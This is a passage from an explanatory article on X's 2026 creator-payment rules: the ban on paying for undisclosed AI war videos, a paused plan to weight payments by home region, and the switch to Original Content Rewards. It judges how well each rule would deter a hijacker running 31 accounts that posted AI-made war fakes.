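An account that X was already paying would have been much harder to replace, because it needed a large audience and someone who could pass an identity check in a supported country. If only one or two of the 31 accounts were earning money, the rule threatened the most valuable part of the network. The operator could not have avoided this risk by posting the fakes from the other accounts, because views there would not have earned the paid account anything.

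But he could have used the fakes to build an audience on unpaid accounts, then stopped posting them before applying for payments. Bier didn't say whether X would look at an applicant's earlier videos.

The rules' effect also depends heavily on whether X suspends payments to the account or to the person. Bier wrote that "users" would be suspended. Because Stripe checks the identity of everyone X pays, X could in principle refuse to pay the same person through any account. That would be a serious obstacle for someone in Pakistan, but X has not said that it does this, and the person might get around it by buying a Stripe account.

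He could also have kept posting war videos and labelled them, if he thought the labels wouldn't lose him too many views. Or he could have switched to another topic. The analyst Tal Hagin told PolitiFact that he had seen accounts change identities to suit the latest crisis. The rule covers only posts about armed conflict, so it would not apply to an account that moved from Iran to an earthquake.

The rules' biggest weakness is that a hijacker already expects to lose the accounts. X can lock him out of a stolen account at any time, whatever he posts, so the threat of 90 days without payment does little to deter him, and nothing if he planned to sell the accounts or use them for scams.

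Finding hijacked accounts quickly would be a better deterrent. If X could always find them within about three days, as it probably did here, their operators would usually lose them before the first payment for a new video. Bier promised both faster detection and the removal of the incentive in his post, but faster detection probably matters more to someone with 31 stolen accounts.

### The plan to pay less for foreign views

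On 24 March, three weeks after the AI rule, Bier announced a change that would have affected far more people. From 26 March, X was to give more weight to views from a creator's "home region" when it calculated payments. He hoped this would stop people from "gaming the attention of US or Japanese accounts". The United States and Japan have the most X users, according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026).

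Under the plan, someone in India, for example, would have earned less from posts about American politics and more from posts about Indian affairs. A creator in South Asia would have earned less from a video made for American viewers whether or not it was fake or labelled, so the plan, unlike the AI rule, did not require X to recognise fakes.

But the change would also have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. One user objected that people in countries with hardly any X users would struggle to earn money. Bier suggested writing about everyday life in Portugal. He added that people abroad were welcome to keep discussing American politics, but "we just won't send money overseas for that content".

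Within hours of Bier announcing the plan, Musk wrote that X would "pause moving forward with this until further consideration". A Community Note citing his post soon appeared under Bier's announcement. According to Social Media Today, some of Musk's favourite users had complained.

Indicator thought concerns about how the plan would work were reasonable, but also saw a growing conflict between Bier and Musk. Bier seemed to want less manipulation and low-quality content on X, while Musk often shared unreliable claims and AI-generated material.

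The plan might have reduced the incentive for the man in Pakistan more than the AI rule did. If he wanted money, he presumably sought views from countries where many people pay for X, and Pakistan is unlikely to be one of them. But X might have treated the Gulf as his home region if he used a payout account in Dubai, or the United States if he connected through an American VPN. Bier did not explain how X would determine a user's home region. He also said the new weighting would favour content for "people who speak your language", which could have left a loophole for anyone posting in English.

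X does not seem to have revived the plan. Its published rules for the programme that replaced Creator Revenue Sharing do not mention home regions.

### Nearly 4,000 accounts removed in July

Bier spent much of the spring trying to reduce payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. On 16 July he posted that X had removed nearly 4,000 accounts from the payment programme that day. Business Today Kenya's *Changes on X Creator Revenue Sharing Program* reproduces the post.

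X removed the accounts for repeatedly begging for engagement with posts such as "I'll follow everyone who replies", not for posting AI war videos. Three such posts were enough for removal, and X's policy team would then consider suspending the account altogether. Bier said Grok now caught all such posts.

He also announced better detection of copied posts. If someone added a watermark or a new introduction to another person's video, X would now credit the paid views to whoever had uploaded it first. X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment period, and Bier said the changes would return more than $1 million to the original creators. If all of that money came from those posts, each had earned about 67 cents on average. At that rate, a person would need a great many copied posts to make a living, which helps explain why people run so many accounts.

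The new system could hurt someone who copies old war footage, because the money would go to whoever uploaded the clip first. It is less useful against AI fakes, because a text-to-video tool makes a new clip each time, leaving no earlier upload for X to find. If the man in Pakistan had posted one of his own videos on all 31 accounts, the system would only have moved the paid views to whichever of his accounts posted it first.

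The July announcement also shows that X could count the accounts it removed from the programme and was willing to publish the number. X has not published a number for the AI rule, perhaps because it was small or because nobody at X thought to announce it.

### Original Content Rewards

X closed Creator Revenue Sharing to new members on 7 August, two days after Bier announced his departure. The programme ended on 7 September, and its replacement, Original Content Rewards, opened to existing members the next day.

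X's main complaint about the old programme was copying. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the incentives had become "misaligned" because some people earned money by reusing other people's work, according to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*. In Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators*, published on 25 August, Jacchia said the aim was to reward new ideas and "focus on quality over quantity". X would not confirm to Digiday what kind of content it hoped to discourage.

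X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, the help page for the new programme, repeats the AI rule almost word for word, with the same penalties and the same starting date of 3 March 2026. X still says it may adjust the rule "as the armed conflict situation evolves".

The table compares the two programmes, using X's help pages.

| | Creator Revenue Sharing | Original Content Rewards |
|---|---|---|
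| Views needed in about three months | 5 million organic impressions | 500,000 Home timeline impressions from verified users, not counting replies |
| Verified followers needed | 500 | 500 |
| Views that count towards payment | Home timeline views from verified users, with more weight for some subscribers | One view per subscriber for each post, with at least half of the post visible in the Home timeline |
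| Undisclosed AI video of armed conflict | No payments for 90 days, then permanent suspension | The same |

X and Roytburg give 500,000 impressions as the threshold for the new programme. Pavithran gives 5 million for both the old and new programmes, but that figure applies only to the old one.

The new threshold may be easier or harder to reach than the old one, depending on who watches. The two thresholds are equal if one view in ten comes from a verified user in the Home timeline. If the share is one in five, an account needs 2.5 million total views, half as many as before, and if it is one in a hundred, the account needs 50 million. Fewer than 1% of users pay for Premium, according to Social Media Today, but subscribers may use X much more than others do.

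People now have to apply to join, and X says it decides within three business days. A reviewer who saw that a 2013 account had recently become "Iran War Monitor" and lost all its old posts would have good reason to reject it, but X does not say whether it checks for name changes. Existing members also had to apply, but those who had already passed the identity check didn't have to repeat it. A hijacker who takes over an account after its owner has joined avoids the application but still has to change the payout details.

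X also barred accounts whose payments were still suspended for a violation when the new programme opened. This would not have kept out most people who broke the AI rule at the start of the war, because a 90-day suspension that began on 3 March ended on 1 June, more than three months before the programme opened.

Pakistan is still not on the list of supported countries.

### Are new AI fakes "original"?

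X now says that posts earn nothing if they are copied, have a visible Community Note, were "created or posted using automated means" or contain "disinformation or misleading content". As written, these rules close several of the gaps in the March rule. A paid account can no longer expect money for a fake satellite image or old footage from another war, even though neither is an AI video.

X still has to notice that a post is misleading, and the only method its help page describes is Community Notes. A creator who posts an old clip with a false caption might also lose only the money from that post, rather than the 90 days of payments they would lose for an undisclosed AI war video.

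It's unclear how X treats AI-generated content in general. Social Media Today pointed out that AI images and videos could count as "created using automated means", but that X had not said so. X probably does not mean to exclude them all, because it would then have little reason to suspend people only for failing to label AI videos about war.

X's programme to stop people from stealing clips could push some of them towards making fakes. Someone who reposts a real video from Tehran may earn nothing because the footage belongs to somebody else, but X's checks for copying would not catch a new AI-generated video of Tehran on fire. That video would still be ineligible for payment if X recognised it as misleading.

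### Results by December 2026

There is little evidence so far of how the new programme has worked. X has not published how many applications it rejected or how many creators it suspended under the AI rule, and no outside researcher seems to have compared war fakes on X before and after September.

One early decision does not suggest a strict policy. X approved Lefkowitz on the first day, Roytburg reported. A few weeks earlier, Lefkowitz had attached a stranger's photo to a dating story that he admitted to Roytburg he had made up. An invented story may count as more "original" than a copied one without being more truthful. This is only one case, and X may have judged his account on other posts.

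X has since added another way to earn money from videos. On 1 November it launched cash bonuses for invited users who post them, according to *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026). Because X chooses whom to invite, a newly renamed account is unlikely to qualify, but a hijacker could still benefit by taking over an account already in the programme.
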